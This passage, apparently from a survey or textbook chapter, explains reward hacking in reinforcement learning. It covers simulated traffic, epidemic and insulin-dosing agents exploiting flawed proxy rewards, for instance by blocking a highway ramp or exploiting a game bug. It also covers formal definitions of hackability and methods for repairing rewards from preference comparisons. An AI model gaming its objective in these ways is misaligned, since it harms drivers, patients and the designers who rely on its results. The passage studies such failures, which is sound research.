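Average speed does not fit the model neatly, though, because it counts every car, including those on the ramp. Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the model covers too few kinds of proxy, since a proxy can respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true utility. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find conditions in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* under which such proxies can also be catastrophic.

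They also show that a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic, provided the number of possible states is finite and people consider none of them perfect. Their example is a railway junction with two switches and therefore four settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes two trains crash at 0. The agent's values match theirs for the other three settings, but it values the crash at 1, so a powerful enough agent chooses the crash. This proves that a catastrophic proxy exists, but it doesn't show that a typical mistake produces one, because the error has to make the worst state look like the best. The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is stronger in this respect, because it covers every incomplete proxy that meets its conditions.

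### Can a proxy be safe for every policy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, look for proxies that can never mislead. They call two rewards R₁ and R₂ *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the returns under R₁ and R₂. In other words, switching from π to π′ improves one return and worsens the other. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may give equal scores to two policies that differ in true reward, but it never ranks them the wrong way round.

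In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

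Even the safe omission becomes unsafe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic with probability 0.9. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but lower on the true reward (1 against 1.9).

The general reason is easiest to see with the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy π takes action a in state s:

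μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E[ Σ γᵗ × 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

The sum runs over all time steps t. The term 1(…) equals 1 if the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The symbols γ and E have the same meaning as in the formula for the return. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, a car that parks at step 69 and never moves again has about half its occupancy in the parked state.

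Apart from the constant factor 1 − γ, a policy's return is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. Each policy is therefore a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair, and each reward ranks the points by how far they lie in a particular direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other, and the set of all policies has room for that step. Skalse and colleagues prove that on this set an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies as the true reward does or give them all the same score. The same is true if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, because that set also has room for small steps in every direction.

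Useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight choices of rooms. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the original theorem, which should require that the policies' occupancy measures not all lie on one line. If they did, any reward that was not constant would rank the policies from one end of the line to the other, so a second reward could only give the same order or its reverse. The finite case is of little help in the simulators, where a neural network can adjust its action probabilities almost continuously.

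By this definition, all nine of Pan and colleagues' proxies are almost certainly hackable, including the four that did no harm. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Under their definition, a pair of rewards also counts as hackable when the neglected policy is very good but hard to find. A reward for washing dishes is hackable partly because the robot could solve climate change instead, which no designer would expect it to learn. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that knowing two rewards are hackable does not tell us whether the policy an agent learns will do good or harm.

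### Proxies that work under familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that picks out reasonable proxies and says how bad a result must be to count as hacking. They use the reference policy for both. A reward R′ is a *correlated proxy* for the true reward R if the following number is above zero:

r = E[ (R′ − J(π_ref, R′)) / σ′ × (R − J(π_ref, R)) / σ ]

R′ and R are the two rewards for a single state and action. E averages over the states and actions that the reference policy π_ref visits, weighted by its occupancy measure. J(π_ref, R′) and J(π_ref, R) are the average rewards under this weighting, and σ′ and σ are their standard deviations, so r is an ordinary correlation between −1 and 1. If a designer rewarded the exact opposite of the goal, r would be −1, and the definition would not treat the bad result as reward hacking, because the reward was never a reasonable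 proxy.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R′ earns less true reward than the reference policy:

J(π, R) < J(π_ref, R)

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this definition as less strict than the one Skalse and colleagues use. If a trained policy scores higher than the reference policy on the proxy but lower on the true reward, the two rewards are also hackable under the older definition. But two rewards can be hackable under the older definition even if training never produces a policy that does worse than the reference on the true reward.

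A positive correlation says nothing about states that the reference policy never visits. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* notes, the true reward there can be arbitrarily bad without changing r. States that it visits rarely have little effect on r. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs of a language model:

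| Output | How often the original model produces it | True quality | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation under the original model is about 0.88, but an agent that maximises the proxy always produces the third output, so average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.4. This meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, even though a designer would probably have been pleased with the proxy. They respond by penalising a policy for visiting states that are unusual under the reference policy.

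### Two measurements of average speed

Pan and colleagues also checked whether reward hacking happens only when a proxy is obviously poor. For each network size, they took one policy from the first 1% of training and the one with the highest proxy reward during training. They ran each policy 30 times and correlated its proxy and true rewards across the runs. Reward hacking occurred even though the correlation was strongly positive in most cases. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones but still high, except for average speed on the merge network, where it was negative.

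Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive correlation for the same proxy. One reason the two results are compatible is that they come from different driving policies. Laidlaw and colleagues used a policy that imitates human drivers, under which cars on the ramp keep moving and fast traffic means short journeys. The earlier measurement used one policy that had barely begun to learn and another that had learned to raise average speed, possibly by blocking the ramp. Neither was meant to drive like a person.

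The second difference is that Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards for single steps, while the earlier measurement compared whole runs. This alone can reverse the sign. In an invented example, each run has one moment of heavy traffic and one of light traffic:

| Run | Traffic | Average speed | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Heavy | 10 | −20 |
| A | Light | 30 | 0 |
| B | Heavy | 12 | −22 |
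| B | Light | 32 | −2 |

Across the four moments, the correlation is 0.98, because speed and true reward are both higher in light traffic than in heavy traffic. But run B has a higher average speed than the other run (22 against 20) and a lower true reward (−12 against −10), perhaps because it held a car back on the ramp. Correlating single steps mostly measures whether speed distinguishes good traffic conditions from bad ones. A designer choosing between policies needs to know whether the policy with the higher speed is better, and comparing whole runs comes closer to testing that.

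Neither paper measured the same policy both ways, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes. The whole-run correlations are also imprecise, because with 30 runs a correlation between about −0.36 and 0.36 is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Why four of the nine proxies were harmless

In Pan and colleagues' results, the proxies with very high correlations did not lead to hacking, and the one with a negative correlation led to the most hacking. This pattern fits the harmless cases but doesn't explain them, since other proxies with positive correlations did harm. The reasons seem to differ from case to case.

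In one of the Riverraid experiments, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks lost points by shooting less, but they also flew better and survived longer, which earned them points for passing checkpoints. Doing well on the proxy therefore achieved most of what the true reward measures. A few agents, however, exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level, where it can survive without shooting or scoring.

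The other three harmless proxies were misweightings, which still include the neglected cost. In the road example, suppose the proxy includes the ramp at a fraction w of its proper weight. The agent then stops where another unit of highway flow is no longer worth the underweighted damage to the ramp:

| Weight on the ramp | Where the agent stops | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | x = 0 | −2 |
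| 1/4 | x = 1 | −2.5 |
| 1/16 | x = 2 | −4.25 |
| 1/64 | x = 3 | −8.13 |
| 0 | Never | Falls without limit |

Starting from −4.25, the agent improves the outcome if the ramp has a quarter of its proper weight and worsens it if the ramp has a sixty-fourth. Whether a misweighting does harm can therefore depend on its size, which may be why underpenalising lane changes did damage and underpenalising acceleration did not. Smooth driving also tends to shorten journeys, because hard braking by one car slows those behind it. An agent rewarded for speed therefore has some incentive to avoid harsh acceleration even when the penalty is too small.

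The COVID-19 proxy that underweighted health was probably harmless because even an uncontrolled epidemic reduces the true reward relatively little. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the minimum value of the neglected attribute, health, was not very low.

Leaving out a cost that did no harm in these experiments may still do harm with a stronger agent. The theorem about omitted attributes applies to an agent that fully optimises its proxy, and these agents may not have done so. In the remaining case, where the Riverraid proxy penalised jerky movement too little, larger networks did no harm but longer training eventually did.

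### How much depends on the reference policy?

Under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues propose, training on the proxy counts as hacking only if it leaves the designer worse off than the reference policy did. The result therefore depends on which reference policy is used. The best COVID-19 policy to emerge while they trained on the proxy had a true reward of −9.18, which does not count as hacking because the reference policy earned −12.26. If the reference had been a government that did nothing, at about −5 by the rough estimate given earlier, the same policy would count as hacking.

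The correlation also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference government tightens restrictions only when at least five people in the town of 1,000 are infected. By the printed formula, it never incurs a political cost, so the proxy and the true reward are equal at every step and r is exactly 1. Yet this proxy led agents to tighten too early. The correlation cannot be used to detect a missing penalty for a mistake that the reference policy never makes.

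A policy can also beat a reference policy that scores poorly while ignoring a serious cost. An agent trained on the true COVID-19 reward earned −2.65. A policy that matched it in every other way but tightened the rules once more, when only one person was infected, would lose another 6.4 points in political cost, more than twice everything else combined. Its total of −9.05 would still be better than the reference policy's.

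Averaging also hides how delays are distributed among drivers. In the earlier example of 24 cars, blocking the ramp saved the 20 highway drivers a total of 286 seconds. An agent that held each of the 4 ramp cars back by a minute would add only 240 seconds, so the average commute would be shorter than with an open ramp. If the open ramp were the reference and commute time the true reward, this would not be reward hacking, even though 4 drivers would each lose a minute to save 20 others about 14 seconds each. A designer who objects to that has to include fairness between drivers in the true reward, because comparing the average commute with that of a reference policy will not detect the unfairness.

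## Can people's judgements repair or replace the faulty reward?

A designer who did not foresee cars parking on the ramp may still notice that something is wrong when watching a run. Judging which of two runs is better is easier than writing a formula that weighs speed, waiting and smoothness against each other. Researchers have therefore tried to learn the reward from such comparisons. The method that has worked best in the three simulators keeps the designer's faulty reward and learns a correction to it. It needs hundreds or thousands of comparisons, which researchers have so far generated with a formula instead of collecting from people.

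### From comparisons to a reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of trajectories, and a neural network learns a reward that would explain their answers. To link rewards to answers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also use in their 2025 paper:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)))

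Here R(τ) is the total discounted reward of trajectory τ. If two runs have equal totals, the person is equally likely to pick either. If one run's total is 2.2 points higher, the person picks it 90% of the time, and if it is 1.1 points higher, 75% of the time. Under this model, people make more mistakes when two runs are close in quality.

Suppose the current reward scores a run with a blocked ramp 2.2 points higher than a run with an open one. The formula then gives a probability of 0.1 that a person would choose the run with the open ramp. If the person does choose it, the loss for this comparison is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. The learning algorithm adjusts the reward to reduce the loss, which would be about 0.1 if the run with the open ramp scored 2.2 points higher instead.

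The network learns from each answer which run was better, but not which of the run's hundreds or thousands of steps made it better, so many different rewards can explain the same answers. In the tomato garden, a reward learned from scratch from 1,800 comparisons was given every time the robot entered a square with a tomato, because runs with more such visits had always been judged better. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. The trained robot stayed on a single tomato square, so the learned reward could also be hacked.

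### Keeping the proxy and learning a correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, takes advantage of the fact that a faulty reward may be right most of the time. The COVID-19 proxy, for example, needs a correction only on days when the government tightens restrictions while few people are ill. PBRR sets

repaired reward = proxy + g

where g is a neural network that takes in a state, an action and the next state. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

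1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask for a preference between every run of the one and every run of the other, which makes k² comparisons.
4. Fit g again from the beginning, using all the comparisons so far.

With k set to 19 for traffic, 39 for glucose and 79 for COVID-19, a round takes 361, 1,521 or 6,241 comparisons.

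The reference policy matters because an agent that has found an exploit may use it in every run. If all of its runs block the ramp, a person comparing them can only judge which blockage is least bad. A run of the reference policy shows the person what the agent should have done instead, and the network learns this from the person's answer.

To fit g, PBRR sorts the comparisons into two sets. D⁺ holds the pairs that the original proxy ranks as the person does, and D⁻ holds the rest. The loss is

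L = L_pref + λ₁ × average over D⁺ of [ g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² ] + λ₂ × average over D⁻ of [ g(preferred run)² ]

where g(τ) is the total correction over a run. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss for the repaired reward. The second keeps the correction close to zero on runs that the proxy already ranked properly. The third applies where the proxy got the order wrong. One could fix such an error by raising the reward of the better run or by lowering that of the worse one, and this term makes raising it expensive.

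An invented example shows why it matters whether a correction raises the preferred run's reward or lowers the other's. Suppose the proxy gives 20 points to the reference policy's run, with an open ramp, and 23.3 to a run with a blocked ramp. A person prefers the open ramp. To predict that answer with 90% probability, the repaired reward must put the open ramp 2.2 points ahead, a change of 5.5. Suppose also that an untried, smoother way of merging would score 22 on the proxy. If the correction raises the open ramp to 25.5, the reference policy's driving scores highest and the agent copies it. If the correction lowers the blocked ramp to 17.8, smoother merging scores highest and the agent tries it in the next round.

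The weights λ₁ and λ₂ both equal 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. They shrink as that set grows, so the network can make other kinds of correction more freely if the answers support them.

### What the method guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, which here means how far the policies tried in each round fall short of the best policy, summed over all rounds. They assume that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. The bound applies to a version of PBRR that sometimes drops the reference policy and compares two other policies from which it would learn much more. This version's regret over T rounds grows roughly no faster than √T, so the bound on the average shortfall per round about halves when the number of rounds goes from 100 to 400. An earlier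 method that learns from scratch has the same bound, up to a constant factor.

In the simulators, nobody knows suitable features in advance, and finding the most informative pair of policies is intractable. The main experiments therefore always use the reference policy, and the regret bound does not apply to them.

Another theorem does apply to this simpler version. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This is because people have already compared this policy's runs with the reference runs. The repaired reward agrees with all their answers, and the policy scores highest on that reward, so people cannot have preferred the reference runs.

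The argument holds only under strong assumptions. People must make no mistakes, and they must judge runs by how far each action falls short of the best available one. The comparisons must cover every run that either policy could produce, which is literally impossible when glucose readings are noisy. The two extra loss terms must vanish, and training must find the best policy for the repaired reward. In the experiments, however, simulated people judge by total reward and can make mistakes.

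Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that PBRR's policy will be at least as good as the reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct a small example in which PBRR settles on a policy that is better than the reference but not the best available. The proxy ranks the new policy above the reference, as the person does, so PBRR makes no further corrections.

### Repairs in the three simulators

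The experiments compare PBRR with five other methods in the three simulators and the tomato garden.

| Method | What it learns from comparisons | Penalty for departing from the reference policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constraint alone | Nothing | Yes |
| RLHF | The whole reward | No |
| RLHF with constraint | The whole reward | Yes |
| Residual reward modelling | A correction to the proxy | No |
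| Residual modelling with constraint | A correction to the proxy | Yes |

After two rounds, PBRR's policies earned more true reward than any other method's in COVID-19, glucose and the garden, and about as much as RLHF's in traffic. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every other method in all four settings and outperformed the reference policy in each. Some of the other methods caught up given enough comparisons, but their true reward often rose and fell from one round to the next, so a designer who cannot see the true reward would not know which round's policy to keep.

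These results came from three training runs per method. To test for statistical significance, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added six more runs per method, discarded the two best and two worst of the nine, and averaged the other five. In traffic, PBRR had no significant lead over the full set of rivals. In each of the other settings, it significantly outperformed every rival in at least one round. This standard is lenient because a method has several rounds in which to meet it. No rival significantly outperformed PBRR after the first comparisons.

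PBRR needs fewer comparisons than its rivals, but two rounds in the epidemic simulator still take 12,482, or about 208 hours of work at a minute each. Many of these comparisons are redundant, since each round's 6,241 pairs involve only 158 runs. A person who answered consistently could rank a round's runs with about a thousand comparisons.

The labels were generated from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, and they may be more consistent than real people's. In the garden environment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the labels noisier by shrinking every difference in return before applying the formula. Shrinking the differences by about a tenth had no effect on PBRR, but halving them made its policies worse.

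Both main parts of PBRR seem to matter. With the ordinary preference loss alone, PBRR was less stable and earned less true reward in every setting. In the garden, that version raised the reward for the few tomatoes the reference policy waters, and the robot stopped looking for others. Giving the competing methods PBRR's loss brought them up to its level only in traffic.

The quality of the reference policy matters much less. Replacing it with a randomly initialised network left performance largely unchanged, so it seems to help by giving the person different behaviour to compare. The proxy reward has to contain some useful information, though. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave PBRR a random reward to repair in the garden, it did not reach a near-optimal policy.

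PBRR is biased towards lowering rewards, which suits a proxy that sets them too high, as one that leaves out a cost usually does. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that it also works with proxies that don't set rewards too high, and they give an example in each of the four settings. By the formulas they later published, only the traffic and garden examples qualify. In the COVID-19 example, they cut the penalty for critical cases to a twentieth of its size, which raises the proxy reward. In the glucose example, the proxy is the cost reward, which is never lower than the health reward for the same step. PBRR repaired the traffic reward, which lacked its speed term, after one round. In the garden, where the proxy penalised visits to three of the tomatoes, PBRR needed more comparisons than before but eventually did nearly as well as possible.

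In all three simulators, new policies trained on the repaired rewards for the usual time did nearly as well as possible. With longer training, the traffic and COVID-19 policies stayed as good or improved, but the glucose policy eventually got worse, which is the least reassuring result. The repaired glucose reward is evidently still a proxy that an agent can exploit, because the comparisons had corrected it only for behaviour that earlier policies showed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means a patient's safety depends on when the designer stops training.

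### Why staying close to the reference policy did worse

Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalizing departures from the reference policy could prevent much of the harm. PBRR outperformed this penalty, even though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave the penalty a considerable advantage. For traffic and glucose, they used the true reward to choose its type and strength, which a real designer could not do.

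They blame the reference policies. A constrained agent maximises

J(π, proxy) − β × (distance between π and the reference policy)

A large β keeps the agent near the reference policy, so it cannot do much better than that policy, while a small β leaves it free to exploit the proxy. If the reference policy is poor, there may be no good setting in between. The reference policies for traffic and glucose imitate only a few demonstrations, and PBRR does not require the agent to stay near them.

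This explanation doesn't apply to COVID-19, where Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same reference policy as Laidlaw and colleagues. Part of the difference there is probably due to how success was measured. The best remedy in the earlier experiments did slightly better than the reference policy, which is a success if the aim is to avoid doing worse than the reference, but it scores only about 0.24 out of 1 on the rescaled measure. The later experiments also used shorter training and smaller batches of data, which may have affected the constrained agents.

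### Rewards from imagined runs

PBRR cannot be used on real patients because it has to produce bad runs before anyone can reject them. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* avoids this problem by having users label part of their own past data. The controller then adapts its dosing to their preferences.

In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS), a method that needs no recorded runs. It begins with a scripted conversation between two copies of Gemini 3, one playing a person with a stake in the task and the other a facilitator. The copies list what people might care about, drop anything that cannot be measured from the available observations, and write a short program to compute each remaining feature. For COVID-19, the features might include the share of people who are critically ill and how strict the rules are. The model also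 estimates the range in which each feature's total over a run would fall.

EARS then generates hypothetical runs by drawing a total for each feature at random from its range. It collects comparisons between hypothetical runs that differ in at most two features, and learns each feature's weight from these comparisons. The reward is the weighted sum of the features.

Suppose a person is choosing between two imagined epidemics, one with 50 more patient-days of critical illness and the other with 3 more days at the strictest stage of restrictions. The printed COVID-19 formula deducts 0.5 points for the illness and 0.3 for the restrictions, so a person whose values match it picks the restrictions. If the restrictions last 7 days instead, the deduction is 0.7 points, and the person picks the illness. These two answers show that the person considers a day at the strictest stage as bad as somewhere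 between 7 and 17 patient-days, and the formula sets the figure at 10. EARS chooses its next question from those for which the remaining possible weights imply different answers, so each answer tends to narrow the range.

No weighting can make up for a missing feature. Political cost, for example, depends on a combination of events, so if the language models list strictness and infections as separate features, a weighted sum of the two totals cannot represent it.

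### How well do these rewards rank runs?

To score a learned reward, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced to measure how well a reward agrees with a person's preferences:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs of runs that the reward and the person put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, a coefficient of 0.27 means that the reward puts 64% of the pairs in the same order as the person, and 0.85 means 93%. The correlations given earlier for Gemini 3's rewards are this coefficient, calculated with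 the benchmark's true reward in place of a person.

The comparisons can come from a language model given a description of the goal. This table compares EARS, using those comparisons, with asking the same model to write the reward directly. Both methods start from a description like one a careful person might write.

| Goal | Model writes the reward | EARS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 without political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 |
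| Glucose, health | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Glucose, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic, mean speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The large gain is in glucose regulation, where a reward has to reflect how bad each glucose level is. The differences for COVID-19 and mean speed are small enough to be due to chance, since each score averages only three attempts.

EARS did much worse on the two goals that combine conflicting aims. For fast, smooth and safely spaced traffic, it scored close to zero, while direct prompting scored 0.27. For COVID-19 with political cost, neither method scored above 0.43. When the description gave the trade-offs in numbers, EARS reached 0.32 on this goal and direct prompting scored no higher than 0.14.

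The weakness on political cost seems to come more from the language model's answers than from its features. When the true reward supplied 2,000 somewhat noisy comparisons instead, EARS scored 0.73 on the same goal. To produce those comparisons, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fitted a function that ranks runs from their totals, because the true reward needs day-by-day events and an imagined run consists only of totals. They fitted it to the same 500 simulated runs on which they later scored EARS. The 0.73 shows that a weighted sum of the features can rank those runs fairly well, but it probably overstates how well EARS would do on new ones, a problem the scores in the table do not have.

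The proposed features matter. When EARS used the simulator's raw observations instead, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for glucose health and from 0.71 to 0.07 for glucose cost.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train any policies on the rewards that EARS produced, because training in these simulators takes a lot of computation. They argue that the coefficient tests how a reward ranks all kinds of runs, not just the best. But an agent looks for the runs that its reward ranks highest, and a single mistake there hardly affects the coefficient. Suppose a reward ranks 500 runs correctly but ranks a 501st run, in which a ramp is blocked, first when it is truly the worst. The reward misorders 500 of the 125,250 pairs, and the coefficient is still 0.992. An agent trained on this reward could learn to block the ramp. The 500 test runs came from agents in training on the true reward, so they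 are unlikely to include many deliberate exploits of another reward.

The coefficient can also help people who write rewards by hand. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between candidate rewards. The practitioners chose rewards that produced good policies 41% more often when they saw the coefficient. In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), practitioners used it while adjusting a reward themselves. Their final rewards led to more successful policies, and they found the work less demanding, but they still went through about 40 versions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses a version of the coefficient to discard rewards written by a language model before using computing time to train racing agents. Using the coefficient as a filter is safer than using it as a final test, because someone still trains agents on the rewards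 that pass and watches how they behave.

### Stating the missing cost as a limit

A designer who knows about a cost but cannot decide on its weight has another option. *Constrained reinforcement learning* keeps the cost separate from the reward and limits it:

maximise J(π, R) subject to J(π, C) ≤ d

Here C is the cost at each step and d is the largest total cost the designer will accept. For COVID-19, C could count each time the government tightens restrictions with fewer than five people infected, and d could be one. The designer then doesn't have to decide whether early tightening deserves a weight of 10.

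Many algorithms for this problem reintroduce a weight but set it automatically. They train on R − λC, raising λ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is below it. In effect, the designer chooses how much of the cost is acceptable, and the algorithm finds the weight that keeps the policy within that limit. This could correct a badly chosen weight, but not the omission of a cost that nobody has thought of.

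Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight such algorithms on simulated people with diabetes. Their simulator comes from the same family as the one in the glucose experiments, but it covers type 2 as well as type 1 diabetes, and the agent recommends insulin doses and meals instead of controlling a pump. They trained each policy on one patient and tested it on nine others. To count as safe, a policy had to keep glucose in the healthy range more than 80% of the time, with an average risk score below 5.

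Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average for the training patients, but none did for the new patients. The seven kept the new patients' glucose in range only 74 to 78% of the time, and their risk scores rose to between 5.7 and 6.6. A policy can therefore satisfy a limit in training and violate it on a patient whose body responds differently to insulin. The eighth algorithm kept even its training patients in range 37% of the time, so stating a limit does not ensure that an algorithm will satisfy it.

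Kwon and colleagues added a *shield*, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations before they reach the patient. It forecasts the patient's glucose for the most likely actions and steers the policy away from any that would take glucose too low or too high. For type 1 diabetes, the shield increased the time in range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the algorithms. All six then met both requirements on average, whereas only one had before. The shield did not help the other two algorithms, and it depends on forecasts that an unannounced meal can make inaccurate.

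Somebody still has to specify the constraint correctly. The agents in this experiment trained on a cost that combines predicted risk with penalties for intervening too often, rather than directly on the two medical requirements. Kwon and colleagues checked that this cost correlates with the medical risk score, but it is still a proxy, and correlation on ordinary behaviour protects a constraint no better than it protects a reward.

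A limit that looks official can also be wrong. *H2-MARL* (2025), a study of movement restrictions during an epidemic, allows at most 6.92 people in hospital per 1,000 residents of each district. The figure is the number of hospital beds per 1,000 people in China in 2022, so a policy could meet the limit while epidemic patients filled every bed. The same study stops a training run and imposes a large penalty when the agent breaks certain rules. The designer must also choose the size of that penalty, as Fox and colleagues did to stop their agent from ending runs early.

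Limits based on the traffic and glucose formulas would be equally incomplete. A limit based on the printed headway term would not stop a car from blocking the ramp, because the term excludes stationary cars. A limit on readings below 70 would prevent most low glucose but would allow a patient's glucose to stay near 590.

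## How well do the three simulators match real roads, epidemics and patients?

The glucose simulator has the most evidence behind it and the epidemic simulator the least. The policies in the reward-hacking experiments have run only in these simulators, but related policies have been used in the real world. One recommended insulin doses for 16 hospital patients in Shanghai, and another set the speed of cars in rush-hour traffic near Nashville.

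### What the US regulator accepted

*In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that in 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control, in which an algorithm sets the dose from sensor readings. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists insulin analogues and glucose sensors among the other products the simulator can help to test. Pan and colleagues call it "FDA-approved", and *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* also calls it "approved", which suggests more than the FDA decided. An algorithm that does well in the simulator can skip animal trials but still needs trials with people. *Diabetes Technology* warns that good simulated performance "does not guarantee" good performance in patients. Simulation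 mainly helps developers to check that a controller is stable, try extreme situations and rule out poor designs.

The FDA-accepted simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Its developers drew the patients' model parameters from distributions that describe people with type 1 diabetes. The reward-hacking experiments use an open-source version with 30 patients for training as well as testing. A developer testing a finished controller tries only a few designs, but a learning agent tries millions of doses and keeps whatever scores well, even if it does so only because the model's equations are wrong.

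The simulated patients in these experiments eat, but they don't exercise or fall ill, and their pumps never miss a dose. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* notes that some other simulators include exercise. Exercise makes the muscles take up more glucose, so a dose that would suit an evening at home can leave a patient's glucose too low if they go for a run an hour later. A policy trained without exercise isn't rewarded for leaving a margin for that drop.

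According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the glucose simulator also left out daily changes in insulin sensitivity and the *dawn phenomenon*, a rise in glucose in the early morning. The same meal therefore had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A 2017 version added both patterns, and its daily glucose curves closely matched sensor readings from real patients. The reward-hacking experiments probably use the older physiology, because Pan and colleagues cite a 2014 description of the simulator.

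### Insulin doses for hospital patients

The most informative human trial is by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. Their patients had type 2 diabetes and received injections, so the policy chose a few doses a day instead of one every five minutes. Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict glucose from the hospital records of 12,981 people, and the policy learned by interacting with this model instead of the UVA/Padova equations. The policy also learned to imitate the doctors' doses, which was meant to keep it within a safe range.

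The patient model's predictions of glucose up to a day ahead were off by an average of 38 milligrams per decilitre, about a third of the width of the healthy range. The policy's doses were still fairly close to those of an expert panel. On 40 past patients, they differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 0.95 for senior doctors and 1.46 for junior ones.

In the trial, 16 patients received doses for five days based on the policy's recommendations. Doctors checked each recommendation and adopted 90.2%.

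| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean glucose (mg/dL) | 200 | 155 |
| Time in the healthy range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time below the healthy range | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe hypoglycaemia. These are good results, but the trial had no comparison group, and people in hospital on a regular diet might have improved just as much with ordinary care. The doctors also rejected about a tenth of the recommendations, which may have included the most dangerous ones. The trial covered only 80 patient-days, so a policy that caused a dangerous low once in 100 patient-days would have had a 45% chance of causing none during the trial.

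There is less evidence for type 1 diabetes. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, mentions a test of learned dosing for high-fat meals followed by aerobic exercise, but it classes such methods as emerging research tools rather than routine care. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, which reviews systems that work without meal announcements, describes a learned controller that its developers evaluated on virtual patients, the same task as in the reward-hacking experiments.

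### What the driver model leaves out

The Intelligent Driver Model controls only how a car accelerates behind the one in front. Lane changes need a second model, whose settings strongly affect congestion at a merge. *Highway Congestion Reduction through Reinforcement Learning Based Eulerian Headway Control* (2024) simulated two kilometres of Interstate 24 in Tennessee with the same driver model and the same traffic software, SUMO. The whole road stayed congested when simulated drivers changed lanes too aggressively, and the main road worked almost as if it had one lane when they were too timid. The researchers tuned the setting by hand until the congestion looked plausible.

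Blocking the ramp raises average speed only if merging slows highway traffic enough, so a different lane-change setting could increase the gain from this exploit or eliminate it.

The model's drivers are also unusually safe and patient. With exact arithmetic, they never hit the car in front, so a policy trained among them learns little about what happens when it brakes in front of a distracted driver. They stop behind a parked car and wait for as long as the simulation runs, whereas real drivers would try to get past and someone would eventually have the car removed.

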